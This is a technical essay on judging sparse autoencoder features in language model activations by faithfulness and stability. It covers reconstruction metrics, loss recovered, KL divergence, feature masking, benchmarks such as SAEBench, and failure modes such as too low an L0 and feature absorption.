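# Faithfulness and stability as tests of the features found in a language model's activations

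## What a decomposition of activations is, and what the two criteria ask

A decomposition of activations rewrites the numbers inside a language model as a sum of simpler parts, in the hope that a person can understand the parts one at a time. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks, usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Judging whether a decomposition is good has proved harder than producing one. Researchers can measure its faithfulness (roughly, whether the parts add back up to the original numbers) and its stability (whether a second attempt gives the same parts).

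A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector, or activation for short. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small model with one layer of 512 neurons, so an activation there is a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron.

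Neurons are often hard to interpret one by one, because the texts on which a neuron takes a high value may have nothing in common. One neuron in that model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes as a network representing more features than it has neurons. Under this explanation, each feature has its own direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the neurons.

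A layer with two neurons and three features shows how this could work. Let the three feature directions be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73), so both neurons are well away from zero. Measuring the activation along the three directions gives −1, 2 and −1, and discarding the negative readings leaves the right answer. But if the first two features are both active with strength 1, their readings are 0.5 each, half the true value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives a general formula in which the reading for a feature is its true strength plus a cross-talk term from every other active feature, proportional to the overlap between the two directions. Cross-talk stays tolerable when few features are active at once, so the hypothesis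 depends on features being sparse.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which a model has a single on/off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in one context only, the model gets that one right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two contexts.

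### Activations as sums of features

If neurons are the wrong unit, the alternative is to look for the directions themselves. A decomposition writes each activation $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + e(x).$$

The $d_i$ are directions of length one, and the full list of them is the dictionary. $f_i(x)$ is the strength of direction $i$ on this token, and it is zero for most $i$. The offset $b$ is the same for every token, and the error $e(x)$ is whatever the sum leaves out. A feature, which many papers call a "latent", is one direction together with the rule that gives its strength. The average number of features active on a token is the L0 of the decomposition. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the dictionary had 4,096 features for 512 neurons, and in their largest run it had 131,072.

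When there are more directions than neurons, many combinations of directions add up to the same activation, so finding the strengths is hard even when the dictionary is known. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is intractable in general. An SAE instead learns to estimate the strengths quickly, using one matrix multiplication followed by a simple cut-off. Bricken and colleagues preferred this to stronger search methods partly because it scales (they trained on 8 billion activations) and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot read.

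In the notation of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, with vectors written as columns, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha L_{aux}.$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions $d_i$, and for this reason *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses "decoder" and "dictionary" interchangeably. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between the two. Some variants add the third, auxiliary term to revive dead features, those that never or almost never become active. The common variants differ mainly in the cut-off $\sigma$ and the penalty $S$:

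- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the strengths, which has the side effect of shrinking features that ought to be strong.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, so L0 equals $k$ and no sparsity penalty is necessary.
- BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that $k$ is only an average; after training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.
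- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises L0 itself, so researchers reach a chosen L0 only by trial and error.

When $k$ is an average rather than fixed, the number of active features can vary widely between tokens. In one BatchTopK dictionary, Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with a single active feature and others with more than 80.

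Other methods fit the same equation. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks perpendicular directions in order of the variance they account for. It finds at most as many directions as there are neurons and generally uses all of them on every token. In k-means clustering, the dictionary is a list of cluster centres, and each activation is reconstructed as the nearest centre. Non-negative matrix factorization requires activations, directions and strengths to be zero or positive. Each method yields a list of directions and a reconstruction, which are all that is needed to compute the two scores.

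### Judging features without an answer key

A dictionary is easy to check on artificial data, because the true directions are known. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) urge the field to prioritize consistency between runs. They drew 16 random directions in an 8-dimensional space, built 50,000 data points from three directions each, and compared what SAEs learned with the original 16. We have no such list of directions for a trained language model. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single number to measure a dictionary's quality, as test loss does for other machine learning models, but reported finding nothing satisfactory.

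Reading the features to see whether they make sense is a weak check on its own. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers, which had learned nothing, still received plausible automatic explanations. This is why researchers are interested in tests that do not depend on anyone finding a feature meaningful.

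Faithfulness is how well a decomposition reproduces the activations and preserves the model's behaviour. One test compares $\hat{x}$ with $x$. The other feeds $\hat{x}$ to the later layers in place of $x$ and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. The two tests can rank methods differently. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried, but harmed the model's predictions less only at the sparsest setting, $k = 16$. Presumably a small error along a direction that later layers rely on harms predictions more than a large error along one they hardly use.

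Neither part establishes faithfulness to the model's computation, which is a stronger notion. Interpretability researchers also use the word for circuits, the subgraphs of a model that are supposed to explain its behaviour on a task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) defines a circuit's faithfulness as the degree to which it replicates the full model's performance. Replicating the performance may not show that the mechanism is the same. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) distinguishes modelling a representation, which an SAE does, from modelling a computation, which is the purpose of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads a layer's input and predicts its output. In Olah's example, the layer computes absolute values and one particular input makes up 5% of the training data. The transcoder develops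 a feature for that input alone, although the layer processes it like any other. Olah describes this result as preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in another toy model, where a cross-layer transcoder replaces a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produces the same behaviour.

Stability is the degree to which independent training runs end with the same features. The features of an SAE have no inherent order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling them in the same way in the encoder and decoder changes the weight matrices but not the function. The length of a direction is also arbitrary, since a longer direction with smaller strengths gives the same sum. Song and colleagues therefore count two dictionaries as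 equivalent if they differ only in the order and scale of their features. Real runs never agree exactly, so a stability score has to pair features up and measure how close the paired directions are.

A stability result also depends on what differs between the runs. Most work varies the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights or the order of the data. Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights and showed every run the same data in the same order. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two runs with 131,000 features each shared about 30% of them. Exact PCA would pass this test trivially, because computing it involves no random choices. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the amount of data, keeping the settings fixed and comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with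 one trained on 500 million.

Researchers can also vary the size of the dictionary, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) does. Gerasimov and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that features vary with dictionary size. Varying the size is a harsher test than changing the seed, and arguably less fair. A larger dictionary has room for finer distinctions, so we should expect some change even if nothing has gone wrong. When two runs differ only in their seed, neither the data nor the design can explain the disagreement.

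### Why neither criterion implies the other

Faithfulness is a useful test because people reading the features cannot see whatever is in the error term. A decomposition that loses half the activation cannot support a claim that the model does not represent something. The test also needs only one trained SAE and some fresh text.

Song and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for wanting stability. People put a lot of work into labelling features, and they must start again if the next run produces different ones. People who steer a model by turning a feature up, or try to remove knowledge by turning one off, assume that the feature is well defined. Stability is also useful as evidence, because a direction found from many random starting points is unlikely to be an accident of one of them. It could still be an artefact of the loss or the architecture, which all the runs share.

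Faithfulness and stability are each easy to achieve without the other. For example, a procedure that ignores the activations and always returns the same arbitrary list of 4,096 directions is perfectly stable across seeds and data samples, but useless as a description of the model. In a space of 512 dimensions, the best single match among 4,096 random directions accounts for only about 3% of an activation's squared length.

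Now take a very large dictionary and let many features be active. Any 512 linearly independent directions can reproduce any list of 512 numbers exactly, provided that all of them may be active and strengths may be negative; if strengths must be positive, a larger dictionary makes up for it. So two runs could both reconstruct perfectly without a single direction in common. Zhao makes the point with rotations. For a dictionary matrix $D$, strengths $z$ and any rotation $R$,

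$$Dz = (DR)(R^{-1}z),$$

so the rotated dictionary does exactly as well as the original. Sparsity is what breaks the tie, because rotating a vector with few non-zero entries usually produces one with many.

A dictionary large enough to have one entry for every training activation can reconstruct all of them perfectly with only one active feature each (an L0 of one). Training would produce this dictionary with every seed, but a different one on a fresh sample of text, so stability would be perfect across seeds but poor across data samples.

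The neurons themselves are perhaps the most awkward case. Used as a dictionary with no limit on L0, they reproduce every activation exactly and are identical in every run, so they pass both tests even though they are polysemantic. Neither score is very informative unless it is reported with the L0 and the dictionary size.

Trained SAEs are far from these extremes, but they too can reconstruct activations well without having stable features. On Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations with those trained on 500 million. They found only a modest gap in reconstruction, but just 2% of the features in the smaller run had a close counterpart in the larger. At 50 million activations, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the largest run, but still only 29% of features matched. Allowing more active features (a larger $k$) normally improves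 reconstruction, but *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens about 64% of features were stable across seeds at $k = 64$, about 56% at $k = 128$ and almost none at $k = 256$.

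## Measuring faithfulness by reconstruction

Every reconstruction score starts from the gap between an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and each one ignores something that another counts.

### Error in the activations

The simplest score is the mean squared error, which is the squared length of the gap, averaged over the tokens of some fresh text:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2.$$

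Mean squared error depends on the size of the activations. If the activations at one layer are ten times as large as those at another, an equally good reconstruction has 100 times the error, so we cannot compare mean squared errors between layers or models.

Explained variance fixes the scale by dividing by the error of a trivial guess, which is always the mean activation $\mu$:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}.$$

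A perfect reconstruction has an explained variance of 1, and one that does no better than the mean has an explained variance of 0. Many papers report one minus this number, called normalized mean squared error or fraction of variance unexplained. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports it alongside cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. If activations average zero and every reconstruction is $\hat{x} = x/2$, the cosine similarity is 1 but the explained variance is 0.75.

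Explained variance counts each direction in proportion to its variance. Suppose that one direction holds 90% of the variance, and that a dictionary captures this direction exactly and nothing else. Its explained variance is 0.90. The general rule comes from Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Let $w_1$ be the share of variance along the first principal component (the direction in which activations vary most), and let $U$ stand for the fraction of variance unexplained. Then

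$$U_{total} = w_1\, U_{first} + (1 - w_1)\, U_{rest}.$$

In the example this is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The example is not extreme, since a single direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the language models that Delisle and Tan studied. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside that direction.

The score also depends on which tokens are included. The very large values behind the dominant direction occur at a few tokens, often the first one in the text. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the dominant direction's share of variance in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97% to 3%, though in Qwen it stayed at 99.7%. Two papers may therefore report very different explained variances for equally good SAEs if only one of them includes the first token.

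### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

When researchers feed $\hat{x}$ to the later layers in place of $x$, they measure the next-token loss: minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. If the loss is $H_{orig}$ for the unmodified model and $H^*$ after the substitution, the simplest score is the increase,

$$\Delta H = H^* - H_{orig}.$$

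Delisle and Tan call this the splice cost, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it delta LM loss. Gerasimov and colleagues subtract the other way round, so in their plots a more negative number is worse. If the loss rises from 3.00 to 3.15, the geometric mean of the probability given to the right token falls by about 14%.

It is hard to say whether 0.15 is a lot without something to compare it with. Loss recovered compares it with the damage from removing the activations altogether. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, define it as

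$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0},$$

where $H_0$ is the loss after setting the activations to zero. If zeroing the layer raises the loss to 10.00, the SAE recovers (10.00 − 3.15) / (10.00 − 3.00) = 97.9% of the loss.

We could instead replace every activation with the mean activation, the baseline that explained variance uses. If this raises the loss only to 6.00, the same SAE recovers 2.85 / 3.00 = 95%, and the share it fails to recover rises from 2.1% to 5%. Zeroing gives the SAE a higher score because the later layers never received an activation of zero in training and may perform extremely badly on it. The score then reflects the baseline more than the SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) also uses the zeroed baseline, so its figures are at least of the same kind as those from SAEBench.

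The baseline also varies from layer to layer. If zeroing the output of a minor component raises the loss only from 3.00 to 3.30, an SAE reconstruction of that output that raises the loss to 3.15 has a loss recovered of just 50%. Papers would be more useful if they always reported the three losses as well as the ratio.

Next-token loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and ignores how it spread the remaining probability over other tokens. It is also an average, so gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. *C²R* (2026), which proposes an extra training term for SAEs, reports a loss recovered of 1 or more for all but one of the types of SAE it tests. With those SAEs, the model predicted the text at least as well from the reconstructions as from its own activations, although a reconstruction can hardly be more faithful than the activations themselves.

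The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids both problems. If the model gives probability $p(v)$ to each possible next token $v$, and $q(v)$ after the substitution, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

averaged over the text. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and never negative, so changes cannot cancel. Suppose that the model gives 50% to the right token, 40% to a second and 10% to a third, and that the substitution swaps the last two. The loss does not change at all, but the divergence is 0.4 ln 4 − 0.1 ln 4, or about 0.42. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the formula generally gives a different value, so a paper needs to state the order.

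Working on image classifiers, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, explain why a small error in the activations does not guarantee a small change in the output. To a first approximation, the change in the output is the error multiplied by the sensitivity of the later layers, and this sensitivity can be very high in some directions. (For a classifier with fixed weights there is some limit on the change, but it may be too loose to be useful.) The divergence, on the other hand, limits the change whatever the model. By Pinsker's inequality,

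$$\sum_v \lvert p(v) - q(v) \rvert \le \sqrt{2\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)}.$$

In the example with three tokens, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.91.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, had earlier proposed expressing the loss after the substitution as the amount of pretraining compute needed to train a model to that same loss. SAEs score much lower on this scale, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. Then a model with a loss of 3.15 needs only (3.00 / 3.15)²⁰, or about 38%, of the compute of a model with a loss of 3.00. The same SAE has a loss recovered of 97.9%. To use this measure, researchers need to know how loss depends on compute for the model in question, and outsiders often do not.

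None of these scores depends on how the model arrives at its output, which becomes important once researchers train SAEs on the output directly.

### Reading error against L0

Since reconstruction normally improves when more features may be active, scores are comparable only at a similar L0. Gerasimov and colleagues give explained variance for several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, all with dictionaries of 16,384 features:

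| SAE type | Explained variance (L0 in brackets) |
|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.833 (62), 0.856 (91) |
| TopK | 0.862 (32), 0.882 (48), 0.892 (64), 0.902 (80) |
| BatchTopK | 0.892 (64) |
| JumpReLU | 0.841 (29), 0.884 (58), 0.902 (93) |

At a similar L0, the JumpReLU SAE scores 0.902 and the ReLU SAE, with 91 active features, scores 0.856. A JumpReLU SAE with only 29 active features scores 0.841, so comparing it with the same ReLU SAE would wrongly suggest that ReLU is better.

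The usual remedy is to train several SAEs of each type at different sparsities and plot error against L0. This gives each type a curve, often called its sparsity–fidelity frontier. The curves show which type has the lower error at a given L0, and how many active features each type needs for a given error. In the table, TopK reaches 0.902 with 80 features, while JumpReLU needs 93. A ReLU SAE with 91 features does worse than a TopK SAE with 32. A type is better by this measure if its curve is below the other's everywhere, but if the curves cross, the answer depends on the L0 that people intend to use.

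Dictionary size matters for a similar reason. Picking one feature out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, while picking one out of 65,536 takes 16, so a single active feature from the larger dictionary can describe the activation more precisely. Dead features contribute nothing, so the nominal size can overstate this advantage. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots a second frontier, with the number of live features on the horizontal axis instead of L0.

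It also helps to plot a simple method for comparison. Karvonen and colleagues include PCA with all its components. Delisle and Tan limit PCA to 64 components, to match the 64 active features in their SAEs. The SAEs do better than both this baseline and an adaptive version of it, but they still leave 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

### What the benchmarks report

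SAEBench has become the usual way to make these comparisons for language models. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. All were trained on the same data in the same order. The main reconstruction score is loss recovered, measured over 3,200 passages of 128 tokens, and the code also computes KL divergence. The evaluation skips special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of a text, because some published SAEs were not trained on them.

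For the largest dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, SAE types differ most when fewer than 100 features are active. BatchTopK performs best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-Annealing and ReLU. Gated SAEs decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, Matryoshka SAEs learn features at several levels of generality, and P-Annealing changes the sparsity penalty during training. Between 100 and 500 active features, all types except P-Annealing and ReLU perform about equally well. Loss recovered generally rises with dictionary size for every type. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new method train SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 200 and train baselines in a comparable way.

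They also describe the frontier as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. Matryoshka SAEs are only middling on reconstruction, but they do best on several of the suite's tests of whether features separate different concepts.

Reconstruction is still worth reporting for a practical reason: it is far less noisy than the alternatives. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each, and tested which scores could distinguish the versions. Only seven of 34 did so with confidence, and four of those were the core reconstruction metrics. Many of the others varied more with the seed and the point in training than with the version. In a companion test on four very different SAEs, mean squared error separated them most clearly. However, a precise score can still measure the wrong thing, and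 Chanin notes that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the features would pass this kind of test.

Newer benchmarks apply the same formulas to different data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) computes explained variance on artificial activations, for which the true features are known, and separately reports how many of those features the SAE finds. The two results can differ widely. In a similar experiment, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs that had an explained variance of 0.67–0.73 but recovered almost none of the true features. For real models, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* gives loss and explained variance at an L0 of 80 and 160, using passages of 1,024 tokens. SAEBench's passages are an eighth as long, so I would not compare numbers between the two, even at the same L0 and dictionary size.

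### Training on the model's output

If what we care about is the effect on the model, we could train for that directly. A standard SAE spends its capacity on whatever reduces squared error, including detail that the later layers ignore. Braun and colleagues compared standard training, which they call local, with two end-to-end methods. The model's own weights stay frozen in all three. Writing $y$ for the model's output distribution and $\hat{y}$ for the output after the substitution, the losses are

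$$L_{local} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \phi \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

$$L_{e2e} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

$$L_{e2e+ds} = L_{e2e} + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi$ is the weight of the L1 penalty and $L$ is the number of layers. The pure end-to-end loss does not require $\hat{x}$ to resemble $x$. The third loss adds a downstream term with weight $\beta$. This term compares the activations $a^{(k)}$ at each layer after the SAE's layer $l$ with their values after the substitution, $\hat{a}^{(k)}$.

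Braun and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with 46,080 features per dictionary. At a given L0 between 50 and 300, each end-to-end method increased the model's loss by less than 45% of the increase from local training. For a loss increase of about 0.145, the local SAE needed 69 active features per token, while the pure end-to-end SAE needed 28. The SAE trained with the downstream term needed 37 for an increase of 0.125. It also had the fewest live features, about 15,000, compared with 26,000 for the local SAE.

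End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, so part of the gain might have come from extra compute. Braun and colleagues checked this by training local SAEs with a larger dictionary and, separately, on twice as much data. Neither change made a noticeable difference. Automated interpretability scores did not differ between local SAEs and those trained with the downstream term at similar L0.

With the pure end-to-end method, the model's output was close to the original, but the activations at later layers were much further from their true values than with a local SAE. The features also differed a lot between seeds, unlike those from the other two methods. Many different sets of features seem able to produce the right output through computations that the model does not normally perform. Adding the downstream term reduced the error in later layers almost to the level of local SAEs, with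 little loss in performance.

Braun and colleagues respond to the objection that a score stops being informative once people optimise for it. They argue that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of the model's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for this directly. I think this is mostly right, but their own experiment suggests that the output alone is too weak a target. An SAE trained to match the output will score well on loss recovered and KL divergence almost by construction, so the error at later layers is the more informative check.

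Local training is still the norm. None of the seven SAE types in SAEBench uses an end-to-end loss, and Delisle and Tan also trained on reconstruction, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Local training is probably favored partly because it takes less compute, since a local SAE can learn from stored activations, while end-to-end training requires running the rest of the model at every step.

Bhusal and colleagues applied a similar idea to image classifiers. They kept the squared error from non-negative matrix factorization and added the KL divergence between the classifier's predictions from the original and reconstructed activations. When they replaced the activations with reconstructions for images that the classifier had labelled correctly, their method kept 100% accuracy for every class, whereas CRAFT, an earlier method that minimises only reconstruction error, fell to 40% on images of trains.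 They worked at the last layer before the classifier's output, with no intermediate layers through which a different route could run, so their success is weaker evidence about the middle of a language model.

### Scoring a single feature by masking it

The scores so far apply to a whole dictionary. To find out what one feature contributes, researchers mask it, which means setting its strength to zero and recomputing the score. For a set $M$ of masked features, the reconstruction becomes

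$$\hat{x}^{(-M)} = b + \sum_{i \notin M} f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

and any of the earlier formulas then applies. For squared error we can work out the effect of masking a single feature $j$ by hand. Since $d_j$ has length one, the error on a token rises by

$$f_j(x)^2 + 2 f_j(x)\; d_j \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

If the SAE's remaining error does not systematically point along $d_j$ or against it, the second term averages to zero, and the feature's contribution is its average squared strength. A feature that is active on one token in 500 with strength 10 therefore contributes about as much as one that is active on every token with strength 0.45.

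Rare features therefore tend to look unimportant, even if they matter a lot on the few tokens where they are active. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this when comparing stable features with unstable ones, which are active less than half as often on average. They masked four unstable features for every stable one and averaged the results over ten random draws. Masking also shortens the reconstruction, which could do damage by itself, so they repeated the test after rescaling each masked reconstruction to its original length.

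Delisle and Tan define a feature's importance as the rise in next-token loss when they mask it, compared with the loss when the full SAE is in place. This keeps the SAE's own error out of the comparison. Two of SAEBench's tests instead add the error back after the edit. Masking feature $j$ then feeds the later layers $x - f_j(x)\, d_j$, so nothing else about the activation changes. Delisle and Tan found that removing a single feature in GPT-2 can raise perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 17%. That is a rise in loss of about 0.16, slightly more than the rise from the entire substitution in the worked example.

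Masking a feature can have a large effect even if the feature carries nothing important, because features can depend on each other. Suppose that two features have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and that both are active with strength 1. Their second components cancel, so together they produce (1.6, 0). Masking the first feature leaves (0.8, −0.6), which halves the first component but also changes the second from 0 to −0.6. Delisle and Tan found that disrupting such cancellation accounts for most of the damage from masking the top-ranked features in four models. When they removed only the part of each feature that lies outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88–100% of the average effect. Adding up the effects of masking features one at a time can therefore give a very different total from masking them all together.

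Instead of setting a feature to zero, Delisle and Tan replaced its value with a random draw from the feature's own distribution, either at every token or only where the feature was already active. They took the 50 features with the largest effects in GPT-2 under each rule and looked for close counterparts in another training run. Only 4% had one under the first rule, compared with 83% under the second, so the top 50 must be largely different under the two rules.

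## Why good reconstruction does not show that the features are right

The scores for a whole dictionary depend only on the sum $\hat{x}$, and many different sets of features can produce nearly the same sum. Researchers can check how many of the true features an SAE finds by using artificial data, where they choose those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE had an explained variance of about 0.67 but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counts as found if some decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly. A TopK SAE found 99.9% of the features, so it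 was possible to recover them from this data.

A similar gap appears on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues report almost the same explained variance for a TopK SAE with 20 active features (0.897) and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 (0.891). The average similarity between a true feature and its nearest learned direction was 0.64 for the TopK SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE.

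### Too many active features, or too few

Allowing more active features normally lowers the error, so the error cannot tell us when to stop. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained TopK SAEs with 128 directions on a toy model that squeezes 22 artificial features into 8 dimensions. These are averages over three seeds, where "found" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, ignoring sign:

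| Active features ($k$) | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 features found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |

The SAE with the lowest loss, by a factor of 34, found the fewest features. An SAE with nine or more active directions in an 8-dimensional space can closely approximate almost any activation, whatever directions it has learned.

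*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports the same problem with 256 features in 64 dimensions. None of 200 ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty recovered the full dictionary, and in the best of the ten settings only 3.6% of features had their own match at a cosine of 0.95. Yet reconstruction was nearly perfect. Given how Plascencia generated the data, the unexplained variance works out to roughly a thousandth or less. The inputs contained four to eight features on average, but the SAEs used 75 to 123, more than the number of dimensions. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the more usual minibatch method across the full range of settings, also failed to recover the full dictionary.

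If L0 is too low, the SAE learns the wrong directions for a different reason. Suppose that features A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1, that A is present on half of the tokens where B is, and that the SAE can activate only one feature on each of B's tokens. If it uses B's true direction, it misses A half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5. If it adds half of A's direction to B's, it is off by half of A every time, for an average squared error of 0.25. More generally, if A is present on a fraction $q$ of B's tokens and the offset $b$ already supplies an amount $p$ of A, the best amount of A to add is $q - p$. This is positive if A tends to accompany B and negative if A tends to be absent when B is present.

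In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this pattern in a toy model with five features, two of them active on average. They initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the directions for those four each picked up some of it. When they made the correlation negative, the directions picked up a negative amount of that feature instead. Negative correlations are probably the bigger worry in real text, since most concepts are unrelated. Their example is a feature for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

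They then built a larger toy model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Anyone choosing between them by error at a given L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also mixed some features but left many correct, whereas at 5 every feature was affected. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

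Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, if there is one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead measure the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, because directions that mix in the same features will overlap. In the toy model, this similarity is lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rises steeply once L0 falls below about 200. A simple classifier that reads a few features was also best at detecting known concepts at roughly this L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which may be too low. However, at one layer of Gemma the curve is nearly flat over a wide range of higher values, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is too low. There may also be no single correct L0, since at 750 they saw signs that some features were active too often and others not often enough.

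Korznikov and colleagues gave all their SAEs the correct L0, and three of the four types still failed, so a correct L0 is not sufficient either.

### Absorption and splitting

Sparsity can also distort features when one concept implies another. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" by a direction $u$ and "lion" by a perpendicular direction $v$. The token "lake" has the activation $u$, and "lion" has $u + v$. Reconstructing the activation for "lion" from the true features takes two active features, each with strength 1.

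An SAE could instead learn one feature with direction $u$ that is inactive on "lion", and another with direction $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$ that is active only on "lion", with strength 1.41. The encoder can do this by computing the first feature's activation as the dot product with $u - v$, which is 1 for "lake" and 0 for "lion". Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens perfectly, but the second needs only one active feature for "lion". This lowers the L1 penalty on that token from 2 to 1.41, so the training loss is lower. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it can use the freed slot for another feature on that token.

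This is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described in *A Is for Absorption* (2024). The first feature would look fine to someone reading examples of where it is active, because they all start with L. But a person using it to detect words that start with L would miss "lion". According to Bal's summary of their results, features in SAEs for real language models failed to activate where their concept was plainly present, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not solve the problem.

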